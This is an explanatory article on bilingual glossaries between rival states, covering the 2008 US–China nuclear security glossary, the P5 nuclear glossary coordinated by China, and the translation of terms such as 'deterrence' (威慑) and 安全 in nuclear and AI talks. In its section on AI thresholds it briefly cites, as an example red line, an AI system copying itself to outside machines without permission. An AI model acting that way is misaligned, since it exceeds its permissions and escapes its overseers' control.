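# Bilingual glossaries of nuclear and AI terms between rival states

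## What a glossary between rivals is meant to do

In a glossary between rival states, their officials or experts explain, in each other's languages, what they mean by the strategic terms they argue over. The two main cases are the nuclear glossary that China coordinated for the five recognised nuclear powers, and the pair of AI glossaries that the Brookings Institution (2024) in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing publish side by side.

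Rival states need a shared glossary even when they have good interpreters. The American and Chinese scientists who compiled the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) had by then been meeting for almost twenty years, with interpreters and bilingual colleagues in the room. They still found that the two sides often understood the same term differently, even when it had been translated correctly. In the preface, they write that the two sides should agree on a term's meaning where they can, and that otherwise each should at least know how the other uses it. A glossary can therefore be useful even for terms on which the parties never agree.

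### The treaty and the five powers

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) has been in force since 1970 (text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to acquire them, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

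Much therefore depends on which states count as nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear weapon or other nuclear explosive device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States meet this definition. Diplomats call them the P5 because they also hold the five permanent seats on the United Nations Security Council. India, Pakistan and North Korea exploded their first devices later, so they fall outside the definition regardless of the weapons they have now.

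Members meet about every five years in a Review Conference to judge how well the treaty is working. States without nuclear weapons use these conferences to press the P5 about disarmament, and the P5 like to have something to show them. The conferences seek consensus, so a quarrel over one region can block the whole final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the May 2026 conference broke down over Iran, much as the previous two, in 2015 and 2022, had over other regional issues.

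Article XI of the treaty also matters for glossaries. It makes the English, Russian, French, Spanish and Chinese texts equally authentic, so no party can settle an argument about a word by appealing to a single original.

### Official and unofficial talks

In Track I diplomacy, government officials meet, speak for their states and can sign agreements. A Track II dialogue is a regular series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) also describes a form in between, Track 1.5, in which serving officials join outside experts but take part in a personal capacity.

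Track II talks are attractive because participants don't have to defend a position. A Princeton University report uses the definition of Joseph Montville, a former American diplomat, who described unofficial contact that explores solutions without "formal negotiation or bargaining for advantage". Participants usually know their government's view well and can say where it might compromise. They can also keep meeting when officials have stopped talking.

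Unofficial talks cannot commit anyone. The practitioners whom USIP interviewed put the most emphasis on what happens afterwards. In their experience, such talks work best when participants carry the results into government, either through briefings and memos or publicly through speeches and articles. Officials eventually have to take over. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as unofficial (Track II) and ended as official (Track I). A glossary suits this handover rather well because it is written down, so an official can use it without having attended any of the meetings.

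### Three formats

A word list is the format that requires the least agreement. It puts each term next to its equivalent in the other language, and the parties only have to agree that the two match. Interpreters can use the list to choose the right word, but it does not define the terms, so it hides any difference in what the two governments mean by them.

Compilers soon find that some terms need more than a paired translation. The National Academy of Sciences and its Chinese partners had about 1,000 terms and could pair most of them. Others had one meaning in the first language but several possible counterparts in the second, so the compilers wrote a common definition and printed it in both. Some had several meanings within a single language, depending for example on whether a soldier or a diplomat was speaking. For many of these, the compilers agreed on a translation but listed the competing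 interpretations next to it. The National Academies had planned from the start to define only about 100 of the 1,000 terms, which roughly indicates how many the experts expected to need more than pairing.

In an agreed glossary, all parties accept one definition per term and print it in each language. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) is one example, in English, Chinese, French and Russian. The group worked by consensus, so any of the five governments could veto any line. That gives the drafters a strong incentive to leave out terms they would dispute, or to borrow wording from a body they all already accept. The P5 entry for "nuclear safety", for instance, is quoted from an IAEA glossary.

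Unlike a word list, an agreed glossary can give the parties a shared understanding of terms for their discussions, without necessarily binding them to anything. The five governments wrote in their foreword that the work has "no legal status", that it changes no term in any treaty or national law, and that the same terms may mean something else in other contexts. A negotiator therefore cannot hold another government to a definition in the glossary.

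A parallel glossary consists of two glossaries with matching headings, in which each side gives its own definitions. The parties have to agree only on the headings. The Brookings Institution and its Chinese partner chose this format so that each team could see exactly what the other meant by a term. Because neither side has to concede a point, the glossary can include contested terms that a consensus text would probably drop. However, readers have to compare the two entries themselves and work out which differences reflect a real disagreement and which are accidents of drafting.

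The definitions in a parallel glossary may differ from a government's own. The American team at the Brookings Institution drew on government publications where it could, but it offers none of its definitions as official and accepts that official policy will supersede them. Such entries are good evidence of how well-informed people on one side use a term, but weaker evidence of how their government would use it in a crisis.

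### Three ways translation fails

People who build multilingual catalogues have long had to deal with mismatched terms, and they grade how closely the terms match. *Definition of Equivalence and Degrees of Equivalence*, a guide for a thesaurus of art and architecture that follows the international standard ISO 5964, has a scale from exact equivalence (English "rosary", French *rosaire*) to no equivalence. The grades in between cover pairs in which one term is broader than the other, pairs that share a general concept but not quite the same set of objects, and single words that the other language can express only with two. Three kinds of mismatch cause most of the trouble between rival states, and the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) illustrates all three.

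In the simplest case, one language has a single word where the other has two. English distinguishes safety from security, but Chinese ordinarily uses 安全 for both and relies on context to tell them apart, as *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains. The distinction matters in nuclear work, where different people handle safety and security and have different concerns. Safety, on the IAEA definition that the P5 Working Group adopted, means proper operating conditions and the prevention of accidents, so as to protect people and the environment from radiation. Security, on the IAEA definition quoted in *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of “Nuclear Failsafe”* (Zhu, 2025), concerns criminal or intentional unauthorised acts. An accidental chain reaction in a storage vault is a safety problem, while the rule that two authorised people must be present,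 so that neither can tamper with material unseen, is a security measure.

The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security, so Chinese nuclear specialists use 核安全 for nuclear safety and 核安保 for nuclear security. The P5 glossary follows this usage. French has separate words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*. Russian *безопасность* also covers both ideas, and the P5 drafters marked security by adding the adjective "physical". Not everyone follows the Chinese convention, so readers need to know a writer's usage to tell what 核安全 means. The Chinese title of the 2008 National Academy of Sciences glossary renders "nuclear security" as 核安全, which the P5 use for safety, while the English version of Zhu's paper glosses 核安全 as "nuclear safety and security".

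A second failure occurs when a term has no equivalent. 安全 is one such term, since no everyday English word is as broad. The nuclear convention has not taken hold in AI, so some translators of Chinese writing on AI use both words. Sheehan writes "safety/security" where the context does not show which is meant, and so does the translator Jeffrey Ding in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from the Georgetown research centre CSET, describes a Chinese draft standard on training data as proposing "safety and security rules", where the Chinese title has a single 安全. Others choose whichever word sounds right. The English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, uses "safety" for 安全 in its title and "security" for the same word in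 its first principle.

An English term can also lack a settled Chinese equivalent. One example is "nuclear failsafe", which means measures against the unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. Zhu considers seventeen suggested translations, eight of which contain 安全, and finds fault with nearly all of them. The most literal, 核故障安全, uses a word for "failure" that normally refers to machinery, so it leaves out human error and bad policy. Another, 核安全管理, makes a Chinese reader think of civilian power stations. Zhu ends by asking for more discussion, arguing that a standard translation is needed before talks on the subject can move from Track II to officials. A missing term is at least obvious to everyone, so people stop and talk about it.

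The third failure, which gives no such warning, occurs when two sides accept a pair of terms as equivalent but the terms cover different sets of real cases. For example, both sides might agree that 人工智能安全 is the Chinese for "AI safety". Sheehan notes that in international discussion the English phrase suggests extreme risks from very capable systems. The Chinese phrase can cover anything from the cybersecurity of AI models to keeping politically sensitive material out of their output. China's internet regulator began requiring 安全 evaluations of recommendation algorithms to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed citizens' economic and social rights. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that important parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

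That judgement is about policy, and it would mislead anyone who applied it to every use of 安全, because what the word covers varies between documents of the same party-state. In July 2024 the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party called for an oversight system for AI 安全, and Sheehan used the surrounding text to work out what the word meant. The phrase appeared alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content. He concluded that 安全 here referred to large-scale threats to the public, which is much closer to the English usage, though he could not tell exactly which threats the leadership meant.

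Suppose China and the United States promise to tell each other about serious "AI safety incidents". A chatbot that spreads forbidden political claims to millions of people might qualify in Beijing but seem a strange thing to report in Washington. Each government could keep the promise as it understood it, yet have grounds to think the other was breaking it. A word list cannot reveal this difference, but a definition might if the drafters test it against cases instead of stopping when it sounds right in both languages.

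### What an AI threshold is

An AI threshold is a defined level of AI capability, computing power or behaviour. Two states treat crossing it as a reason to act, though the action could be as mild as a telephone call. A threshold could be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, a number of calculations used in training, or a system copying itself to outside machines without permission. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists recommended "red lines", which Sheehan describes as lines that frontier AI development should not cross. Red lines are stricter than other thresholds because they prohibit the crossing.

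States can have thresholds without naming them, and this is a large part of the danger. The American experts at the Brookings Institution define unintentional escalation as military activity that crosses a threshold "considered significant by one or more of the participants" when the acting state did not intend or foresee it. By that definition, a state can escalate unintentionally by crossing a threshold its rival never disclosed, and can learn that the threshold exists only when the rival responds.

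Naming the line helps only if both states would agree on which events cross it. If state A's wording covers more cases than state B's, some events will count as crossings for A but not for B. A will protest or respond more harshly, and B will see this as a pretext. Because B will not have reported the event, A will suspect concealment. This can happen even if neither state is lying, and it is most likely in a crisis, when there is little time to ask what a word meant.

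The NPT's definition of a nuclear-weapon state is about as good as such wording gets. It rests on an explosion, which is hard to hide, and on a date, and it picks out the same five states in every authentic language. The phrase "or other nuclear explosive device" stops a state from escaping the definition by claiming that what it exploded was not a weapon. A threshold set in computing power could work nearly as well if the two states agreed on how to count and could check each other's figures. Capability and behaviour are harder to define because the wording has to use terms such as "control", "autonomous" or 安全 itself, and the two sides would first have to compare what each term covers.

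## The first nuclear and cyber glossaries between rivals

American and Chinese scientists compared their nuclear terms well before anyone tried the same for AI. They decided in April 2006 to write a joint glossary of nuclear security terms, and the American side presented it publicly on 20 November 2008. *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (Physics Today, 2008) described it as the first Chinese–English glossary of its kind. Most of its terms caused little trouble. The important exception was "deterrence," over which the two countries' experts kept misunderstanding each other even after the two teams agreed on a definition.

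### How the compilers worked

The American team came from a standing committee of the National Academy of Sciences, and the US Department of Energy paid for its work. The Chinese team came from the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, part of a peace association that describes itself as non-governmental. Ming-Shih Lu, who had retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the five Americans, who included the physicist Richard Garwin and the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston. Tian Dongfeng chaired the ten Chinese. Although the Chinese members took part unofficially, eight of them, including Tian, worked at the China Academy of Engineering Physics or the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, which are at the centre of China's nuclear-weapons research.

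The Chinese group drew up the first list of terms. The teams then worked mostly by email, met in September 2006 and March 2007, and sent a draft to six American and ten Chinese reviewers. Qian Shaojun, who led the Chinese review, was a senior researcher in the army's General Armament Department. The reviewers commented on the draft but did not endorse the result. The teams settled the text in November 2007, and Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) reports that the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008 then held up publication by two months. (The Chinese edition's printer was in Mianyang, in that province.)

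The compilers preferred to borrow definitions rather than write them. They looked first for an international document, then an official government one, then a reputable reference work. They gave a source for each definition, marked "From" if they copied the wording and "Modified from" if they changed it. This works well for a term like "direct-use material", which they could take from an existing source on nuclear safeguards. The method is less suitable when the two countries use a term differently. If the compilers translate a definition from one side's literature, the entry looks agreed in both languages but records only that side's usage.

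### What the entries contain

The book has an English–Chinese half and a Chinese–English half, with the two languages in facing columns and a pronunciation guide after each Chinese term. Its subjects include arms control treaties, nuclear strategy, test monitoring, inspections and basic physics. It also covers both countries' political vocabularies. The index lists "hegemonism" and "comprehensive national power", which are common in Chinese writing, and American phrases such as "tailored deterrence" and "new strategic triad". It also lists "information warfare".

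Most entries match the English and Chinese terms without defining them. This does no harm for technical terms such as "fast neutrons". But "no-first-use of nuclear weapons" (不首先使用核武器), the central promise of China's nuclear policy, is also undefined. So is "launch-on-warning", which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack but before anything has landed. A reader therefore cannot tell from these entries whether a Chinese launch on warning would break the promise. The compilers treated a related phrase more fully. According to Physics Today, "self-defensive nuclear strategy", China's official description of its no-first-use policy, was among the terms that needed more than simple matching.

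Where usage varied, the compilers could print several definitions. "Nuclear weapon" has four, including one from NATO and one from the Russian government. "Nuclear first strike" has two. One describes an attack so destructive that the victim cannot launch a major counterstrike, and the other describes any initial attack on an opponent's strategic nuclear forces. Only the second would cover a limited attack on a few missile silos. For "limited deterrence", the compilers wrote that there was no consensus and added notes on two ways people use the term.

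The most stubborn dispute was over "assassin's mace" (*shashoujian*). American analysts use the phrase for a supposed Chinese strategy of defeating a stronger opponent with a sudden technological blow, especially in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese team at first refused to include it, dismissing it as American jargon. Lu told Physics Today that they agreed after learning that Jiang Zemin, the former Chinese president, had once used the term in a speech. The entry defines the mace as a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly at an adversary, and as a metaphor for a special skill used at a critical moment. Those are reasonable dictionary senses, but they leave out the disputed meaning, so an American who looked up the term would not learn whether China had such a strategy.

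Some differences between the columns are plain mistakes. The English column defines the "false-alarm rate" as the share of alarms "triggered by real events", while the Chinese column correctly defines it as the share triggered by events that are not real. Under "fissionable material", the English column gives uranium-236 as an example of a material that is fissionable but not fissile (only sufficiently fast neutrons can split it), while the Chinese column gives uranium-238. Both examples are correct, so the slip is harmless here, but it would not be in a treaty that listed controlled materials.

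The compilers made a mistake even with 安全, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Their English entry on the convention that protects nuclear material uses the phrase "protecting the safety of nuclear material and preventing nuclear terrorism", but protection against terrorists is a matter of security. The Chinese entry uses 安全, so most likely someone translated the Chinese and picked the wrong English word. Sixteen reviewers had the draft, and these errors still reached print. That is a reason to have someone translate each definition back into the other language before anyone relies on it, even the undisputed ones.

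### Deterrence and 威慑

The standard Chinese translation of "deterrence" is 威慑 (*weishe*). The glossary has several entries around it:

| English term | Chinese term | Definition in the glossary |
|---|---|---|
| deterrence | 威慑 | Preventing an action by making an adversary fear the consequences |
| compellence | 威逼 | Using a threat of force to make an adversary take a desired action |
| nuclear deterrence | 核威慑 | Preventing a nuclear attack by threatening unacceptable nuclear retaliation |
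| dissuasion | 劝阻 | In American usage, persuading other powers not to begin a military competition |
| deterrence of diversion | 遏制转用 | None |

The English and Chinese columns of the entry for "deterrence" cite the same page of the same source, and the Chinese follows the English closely. A cross-reference leads to "compellence", where a note distinguishes compellence, which tries to stop an action already under way, from deterrence, which tries to prevent a future one. In the glossary, then, 威慑 refers only to prevention.

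Many Chinese experts do not use the word that way. The best-known account of the difference is by Li Bin, a physicist who once directed the arms control division of the institute that supplied five of the ten Chinese compilers. In *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (2015), Li wrote that 威慑 "actually means 'coercion'" and that this is not a translation error. He made the argument at more length in his introduction to *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), which he edited with Tong Zhao.

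In American theory, a state deters when it threatens punishment to make a rival give up something it wants to do, and compels when it uses a similar threat to make the rival do something it does not want to do. The economist Thomas Schelling coined "compellence" for the second, and American scholars treat both as kinds of coercion. They distinguish the two by whether the threat is meant to preserve or change the status quo. The distinction has practical use because the same threat is more likely to succeed at deterring than at compelling. American scholars also regard nuclear deterrence as more legitimate than nuclear compellence, and so, Li observes, the United States gladly describes its own nuclear policy as deterrence.

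Li accepts that this works for a large, isolated conflict such as a surprise nuclear attack, but he objects to applying it to small conflicts and large ones that grow out of them. Suppose a state invades its neighbour with conventional forces and occupies some territory. The neighbour prepares a conventional counterattack, and the invader threatens to answer it with nuclear weapons. Viewed alone, this last step looks like deterrence because the threat preserves the situation as it then stands, but viewed as part of the whole sequence it is compellence, because the invader is using nuclear weapons to make its victim accept the loss of territory. In a border dispute that has lasted for decades, it may be impossible to establish who first changed the status quo.

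According to Li, Chinese scholars tend to look at the whole sequence and often don't separate the two ideas. When they say "nuclear deterrence" they mean roughly what Americans mean by "nuclear coercion". This would explain why Chinese experts have so often criticised nuclear deterrence while American experts defended it as purely defensive. The Chinese experts were objecting to the use of nuclear threats to compel an opponent. In a 1995 white paper, China's government criticised "nuclear deterrence based on the first use of nuclear weapons". Such a policy would let the invader in Li's example make its threat.

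Li's example also shows how much the glossary leaves unsettled. Under the note on compellence, the invader's threat counts as deterrence because the neighbour's counterattack has not begun. According to the note on "nuclear deterrence", such threats could in principle be used against conventional attacks too. The two teams had therefore agreed, in both languages, on definitions that classify as deterrence a threat that many Chinese scholars would call coercion.

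Chinese military texts support Li's view that the word has a broad meaning. The Heritage Foundation's *Evolving Chinese Thinking About Deterrence* quotes the Chinese army's 2011 volume of military terms, which defines a strategy of 威慑 as displaying or threatening armed power "in order to compel an opponent to submit". *Understanding Weishe* (Rice, 2025) examines a larger set of Chinese military textbooks. These give strategic 威慑 two basic functions, to stop the other side from doing something and to make it do something, and add that the essence of both is to make the other side submit.

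Rice also found that the Chinese term covers actions that few Americans would call deterrence. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defense University, lists exercises and displays of advanced weapons as activities of military 威慑, along with information attacks and military strikes "of a warning nature". In wartime, surgical strikes can also count. A Chinese plan could therefore use a word that interpreters would normally translate as "deterrence" for an operation that Washington would describe as a cyberattack, or even as the opening of a war.

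However, two concepts can be distinct even when some cases are hard to classify. Li's own example depends on the distinction, because he needs both words to explain why a threat that looks like deterrence is really compellence. American theory can describe the case fairly easily, as an invader deterring a counterattack in order to complete an act of compellence. The Chinese military authors also make the distinction, listing stopping and compelling as separate functions, and the 2011 volume of terms divides 威慑 strategies into offensive and defensive ones. Chinese even has a separate word for compellence, 威逼, which the 2008 glossary uses. Rice adds that the foundations of strategic 威慑 are not very different from those of classic Western deterrence theory. Both require the capability to act, the determination to do so, and communication of the threat.

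On this evidence Li is right about what the word covers, but his explanation of why it covers so much is weaker. He traces the broad meaning to a holistic tradition in Chinese philosophy and to a worry about states that use nuclear threats to cover aggression. The military authors use the same broad meaning with no sign of that worry, and treat the ability to compel an opponent as useful. In 2022 the Communist Party's congress called on the army to build a strong strategic 威慑 force. An American who read "deterrence" there would expect forces meant to prevent an attack, whereas Rice reads the phrase as a call for a system of coercion short of war. Li's philosophical explanation does not help the American decide which reading is right in a given document, though the surrounding text might.

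The compilers could have dealt with much of this in a sentence. They had promised in their preface to give varying interpretations where a term had several meanings, and under "dissuasion" they warned readers that the French *la dissuasion* essentially means deterrence. They gave no such warning about 威慑, although Chinese was one of the glossary's two languages. The rule about borrowing definitions may explain the omission, since a single borrowed definition was enough to fill the entry. The make-up of the Chinese team may also have contributed. Most of its members were technical experts, and Li notes that technical experts in China have been the readiest to adopt the Western definition of another term, "strategic stability".

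A different Chinese word would have only partly helped. When American strategists began to speak of "arms control" in the 1950s, French officials were uneasy because *contrôle* suggests inspections. David Santoro, then at the research institute Pacific Forum CSIS, recounts in WMD Junction's *Coming to Terms with Nuclear Terms* that they remained uneasy until they understood that *maîtrise*, or management, was the better translation. Chinese also has alternatives. For "deterrence of diversion", which means keeping states from diverting nuclear material, the compilers chose 遏制, which is closer to "containing" or "checking". If interpreters used it for American nuclear deterrence, an American speaker might sound less threatening in Beijing. But Chinese officers would still use 威慑 (*weishe*) for their own broader concept, and interpreters would still have to find an English word for it. Rice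 avoids the problem by leaving *weishe* untranslated.

### After publication

The compilers planned to keep revising the glossary. They put it online in a format that would let readers see each revision next to the original text, and planned to review the list of terms after about a year. According to the National Academies, reviews of the glossary's impact took place and the compilers added a few terms. The Academies' summary of the project gives no findings from those reviews, so evidence of the glossary's influence has to come from how people used it.

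The glossary led to regular Track II dialogues, held by the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies, the US Naval Postgraduate School and Pacific Forum CSIS, in which American and Chinese scholars used it as a starting point for discussing key nuclear definitions. Santoro judged that such discussions had already proved useful for avoiding misperceptions, although his own institute was one of the organisers. The National Academies also credit the project with leading to the P5 glossary. Raymond Jeanloz, who chaired the parent committee on the American side, told Physics Today that the process had been "enormously useful" because the Chinese discussions brought out ambiguities in the translations. This mainly helped the participants and did not help readers of the entry on 威慑.

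The wider misunderstanding continued after the glossary was published. Four years later, Sethi (2012) wrote in *Can China and The U.S. Speak ‘Nuclear’?* that the two countries still had no common definition of deterrence, and repeated a description of their dialogue as "chickens talking with ducks". The Star's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024) quotes a Chinese strategist named Jiang making much the same complaint. Jiang credits unofficial dialogue since the start of the century with showing the two sides that they disagreed about the word. He adds that some Chinese scholars associate American talk of deterrence with humiliation and bullying, a reaction that the glossary's definition would not prepare an American for.

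Li considers several glossaries, including the 2008 one, a useful first step but not enough to remove misunderstandings that come from different beliefs. One of his examples is the term "arms race". China has long pledged not to take part in one. According to Li, Americans usually use the term for two rivals that each build weapons because they fear the other, while Chinese speakers always use it for a contest for global dominance. China could therefore build a larger missile force to get past American missile defences without breaking the pledge as Beijing understands it, but many Americans would see this as a broken promise. A definition could fix this fairly easily if the drafters thought to ask whether such a build-up counted as an arms race.

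Other misunderstandings come from how each side thinks about threats rather than from the meaning of a term. American analysts usually begin with an enemy and ask what it can do and what it intends. According to Li, Chinese analysts begin with situations in which China is vulnerable, and they particularly fear falling behind in technology. They therefore worry both that American missile defence might stop Chinese missiles and that the research might produce discoveries that China lacks, even if the United States never deployed the system. American experts readily understood the first worry and have discussed it with Chinese experts for decades. Li wrote in 2015 that the second had been ignored in every nuclear dialogue between the two countries, and defining "missile defence" would not have brought it up.

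## The P5 nuclear glossary under Chinese coordination, 2011–2015

Soon after the American and Chinese scientists finished their glossary, the governments of the five recognised nuclear powers took up the same task, which they first discussed in London in September 2009. Des Browne, then Britain's defence secretary, had proposed the meeting as a technical conference where the five states' nuclear laboratories would work on verifying disarmament. The agenda had widened by the time the five met, and most participants were policy officials, according to Hoell and Persbo's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), which draws on interviews with more than 60 officials and experts. The five states' joint statement, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), included "sharing definitions of nuclear terminology" among the ways to understand each other better.

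### Why the five chose a glossary, and why China led it

In 2010 the members of the NPT agreed on a 64-point action plan. It called on the P5 to reduce the number and role of their nuclear weapons and, in Action 5, to "further enhance transparency and increase mutual confidence". It also asked them for regular reports on a standard form. The P5 met in Paris in summer 2011 and set up a working group to write an agreed glossary, which they said would make their consultations more efficient. *The Art of the Possible* (Berger and Chalmers 2014) adds that the participants had realised differences over terms could hold up later talks on transparency and arms control. The worry is sensible, since nobody can compare five reports on "deployed warheads" until all five governments count the same objects under that name.

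A glossary also had the advantage of disclosing nothing about anyone's arsenal. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were willing to publish some totals for their weapons, but China and Russia were not. The reporting form the five agreed on in 2014 had only general headings and required no figures, and China's report left out the size and make-up of its forces. The five could work on a glossary without settling that disagreement, and it would give them something to present at the 2015 Review Conference. They needed something because, according to Berger's *Great Expectations*, outsiders were making "loud and frequent demands" for concrete results by 2014.

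The five states divided up the work, with the United Kingdom leading on verification, France on the reporting form and China on the glossary (Chandley, *The “P5 Process” History and What to Expect in 2015*, 2015). In Washington in June 2012, they approved a work plan for the Chinese-led group. An American official told reporters that China had never before chaired a P5 group of this kind on nuclear issues (Taipei Times, *China set to lead key talks on nuclear terms glossary*, 2012).

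The Americans hoped the glossary work would produce more than definitions. Rose Gottemoeller, then acting under secretary of state for arms control, said Washington had been discussing nuclear doctrine and strategy with Moscow for over forty years but had no similar dialogue with China. Stephen Rademaker, a senior State Department official under George W. Bush, thought the United States wanted the group to start the conversation about Chinese capabilities that Beijing had long resisted in bilateral talks.

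Nobody quoted in these accounts gives China's reasons for taking the lead, but the role probably appealed because it let China make a visible contribution without publishing figures on its arsenal or opening a site. Analysts regarded China as the most secretive of the five states. The Arms Control Association estimated that it had about 240 warheads, compared with about 5,000 for the United States and 5,500 for Russia, and a state with a small force has more to lose by revealing the details.

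### Whether the 2008 glossary led to this one

The National Academies state that the US–China glossary of 2008 "led to" the P5 glossary. The timing fits, since the London meeting took place ten months after the Americans presented the earlier book. China was a partner in both projects, and both glossaries seem to have had the same Chinese publisher. The National Academy of Sciences published the 2008 glossary jointly with Atomic Energy Press in Beijing, and China Atomic Energy Press published the P5 edition.

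However, a P5 official told Hoell and Persbo that the idea came from treaty negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union, where the two sides had to narrow their differences over what a term meant. The text of the P5 glossary partly supports this. Several of its missile entries read like the definitions attached to US–Soviet arms treaties, including the entry for "self-contained dispensing mechanism", the device that aims and releases a missile's warheads separately. The five states do not mention the 2008 glossary in their foreword or in any of their joint statements from 2009 to 2015. Definitions shared by the two glossaries would be weak evidence that one influenced the other, because both groups borrowed heavily from the IAEA.

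"Led to" is too strong on this evidence. The 2008 project gave China a precedent and some practical experience, which may be why China was ready to lead, but nothing shows that the project gave the five governments the idea.

### How the working group reached its text

China's initial call for terms produced a list of more than 2,000. By early 2013 the group had cut this to between 200 and 300, all in English. The experts then negotiated a single English definition for each term and left the Chinese, French and Russian translations until last. They met in Beijing for two days each September from 2012 to 2014 and stayed in regular contact between meetings. At the second meeting they set milestones for what the five states called the "first phase" of the glossary, to be ready for the 2015 Review Conference.

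Every definition needed consensus. In October 2014, a month after the last of the three meetings, Berger and Chalmers wrote that the work was behind schedule because of "unspecified substantive disputes" and that translation had not yet begun. They expected the five states to present a glossary anyway, "perhaps minus any divisive terms".

That is probably what happened. The finished edition has 227 terms, so almost nine in ten of the terms on the original list were dropped. Most must have gone simply because 2,000 was too many. But the five did not list the terms they had failed to agree on, so a reader cannot tell a disputed term from one that nobody thought important. The 2008 glossary recorded disagreement more openly, as in its note on "limited deterrence". A similar note in the P5 glossary would have shown every other NPT member where the five disagreed, which may be why they did not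 include one.

In London in February 2015, the P5 announced that the first edition would be ready for the conference. The Chinese publisher printed it in April, and China submitted it to the United Nations on behalf of all five in its *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015).

### What the 2015 edition contains

The P5 Working Group arranged the terms in six chapters and an appendix:

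| Part | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control and disarmament | 15 | nuclear weapon, nuclear parity |
| Nuclear testing and monitoring | 25 | underground nuclear test, infrasound monitoring |
| Production of nuclear material | 28 | high enriched uranium, yellowcake |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 55 | special inspection, material unaccounted for |
| Nuclear energy | 27 | pressurized water reactor, burnup |
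| Nuclear safety and security | 15 | radiation sickness, shielding |
| Appendix | 62 | treaty names, basic physics, transparency |

A third of the terms in the chapters are about non-proliferation, mostly the IAEA's system of inspections and accounting for nuclear material. Those inspections apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons. Only 15 terms are about arms control and disarmament, and 10 of those describe missiles, launchers, warhead stages and other hardware.

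The technical definitions are often very good. The glossary defines high enriched uranium as uranium containing 20% or more of the isotope uranium-235. Low enriched uranium has less than 20% but more than natural uranium, which has about 0.7%. The definitions meet at 20% with no gap or overlap, the threshold is the same in all four languages, and a laboratory can measure whether a sample reaches it. The glossary also classifies high enriched uranium as a "direct use material", meaning that someone could make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further or converting it into another element or isotope.

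The glossary defines a nuclear weapon as a weapon assembly capable of producing an explosion and massive destruction from energy released instantaneously by self-sustaining fission, fusion or both. The 2008 glossary contained four definitions of the term, so agreement among five governments on one was some progress. Readers could still disagree, for example, about whether a weapon stored in pieces is an "assembly" that is "capable" of exploding, which would matter to anyone using the definition to count weapons.

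The political definitions are looser, which tends to favour the five. The glossary defines nuclear disarmament as the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons "and any measure contributing hereto", and says the term can also mean that end state. Under this wording, a government could count even a seminar as disarmament if it thought the seminar helped. The definition has no timetable and does not require a state to destroy anything.

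The entry for nuclear arms reduction is stricter because it requires a fall in numbers. But the fall can be in deployed warheads, non-deployed warheads, or both, so a state that moved warheads from its missiles to a warehouse could say it had reduced its deployed arms. Nuclear arms control covers only limits that states have mutually agreed, so China's unilateral promise never to use nuclear weapons first would not qualify.

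The appendix defines transparency as a state's voluntary disclosure of information about its national security policies, "based on the principle of undiminished security for all". It gives the normal purpose as improving mutual understanding and providing assurances about strategic intentions and capabilities. This wording suits China rather well and would give little help to a diplomat who wanted warhead numbers from Beijing. A state that explains its policy in general terms but keeps those numbers secret has still disclosed information about its policies, and it can justify the secrecy by the need to protect its security.

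### Where the four languages differ

The four versions do not always match. The French definition of a nuclear weapon describes the fission or fusion as self-sustaining and *contrôlée* (controlled). This word does not appear in the other three versions and is wrong, because controlled reactions happen in power reactors. The English entry for spontaneous fission, in which a nucleus splits without an outside trigger, describes the process as otherwise the same as fission caused by a neutron, while the Russian entry calls it completely different.

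A mistake in the chapter on monitoring could matter more. The English text defines a primary seismic station as one used to detect shock waves from an event that might be a nuclear test. The Russian text instead uses a word for aftershocks, so read literally, it describes a station used to detect the smaller tremors that follow the event.

The difference between the English and French entries for "nuclear stockpile stewardship" looks more deliberate. The English text describes any country's scientific programme for keeping its warheads safe, secure and effective without test explosions. The French heading labels it an American programme. A French reader might therefore reasonably conclude that the term does not apply to France's own work, even though France has also given up test explosions.

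These differences may be partly due to the timetable. The experts negotiated in English, and if translation had not yet begun in October 2014, the translators had at most six months before the book was printed. The foreword does not specify which language prevails where the versions conflict. Even the French term for "arms control" varies. The chapter headings and the entry itself use *maîtrise*, which avoids the old confusion with inspections, but the French foreword uses *contrôle* in the name of the same chapter.

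### What the five left out

The 2015 edition does not define deterrence, strategic stability, no first use or alert status, and none of these terms appears in its English index. The "Strategic Policy" section of the first chapter has a single entry, nuclear parity. The five states define it as a condition in which two nations' nuclear forces are perceived as roughly equal in quantity, quality and effectiveness, but they do not specify by whom.

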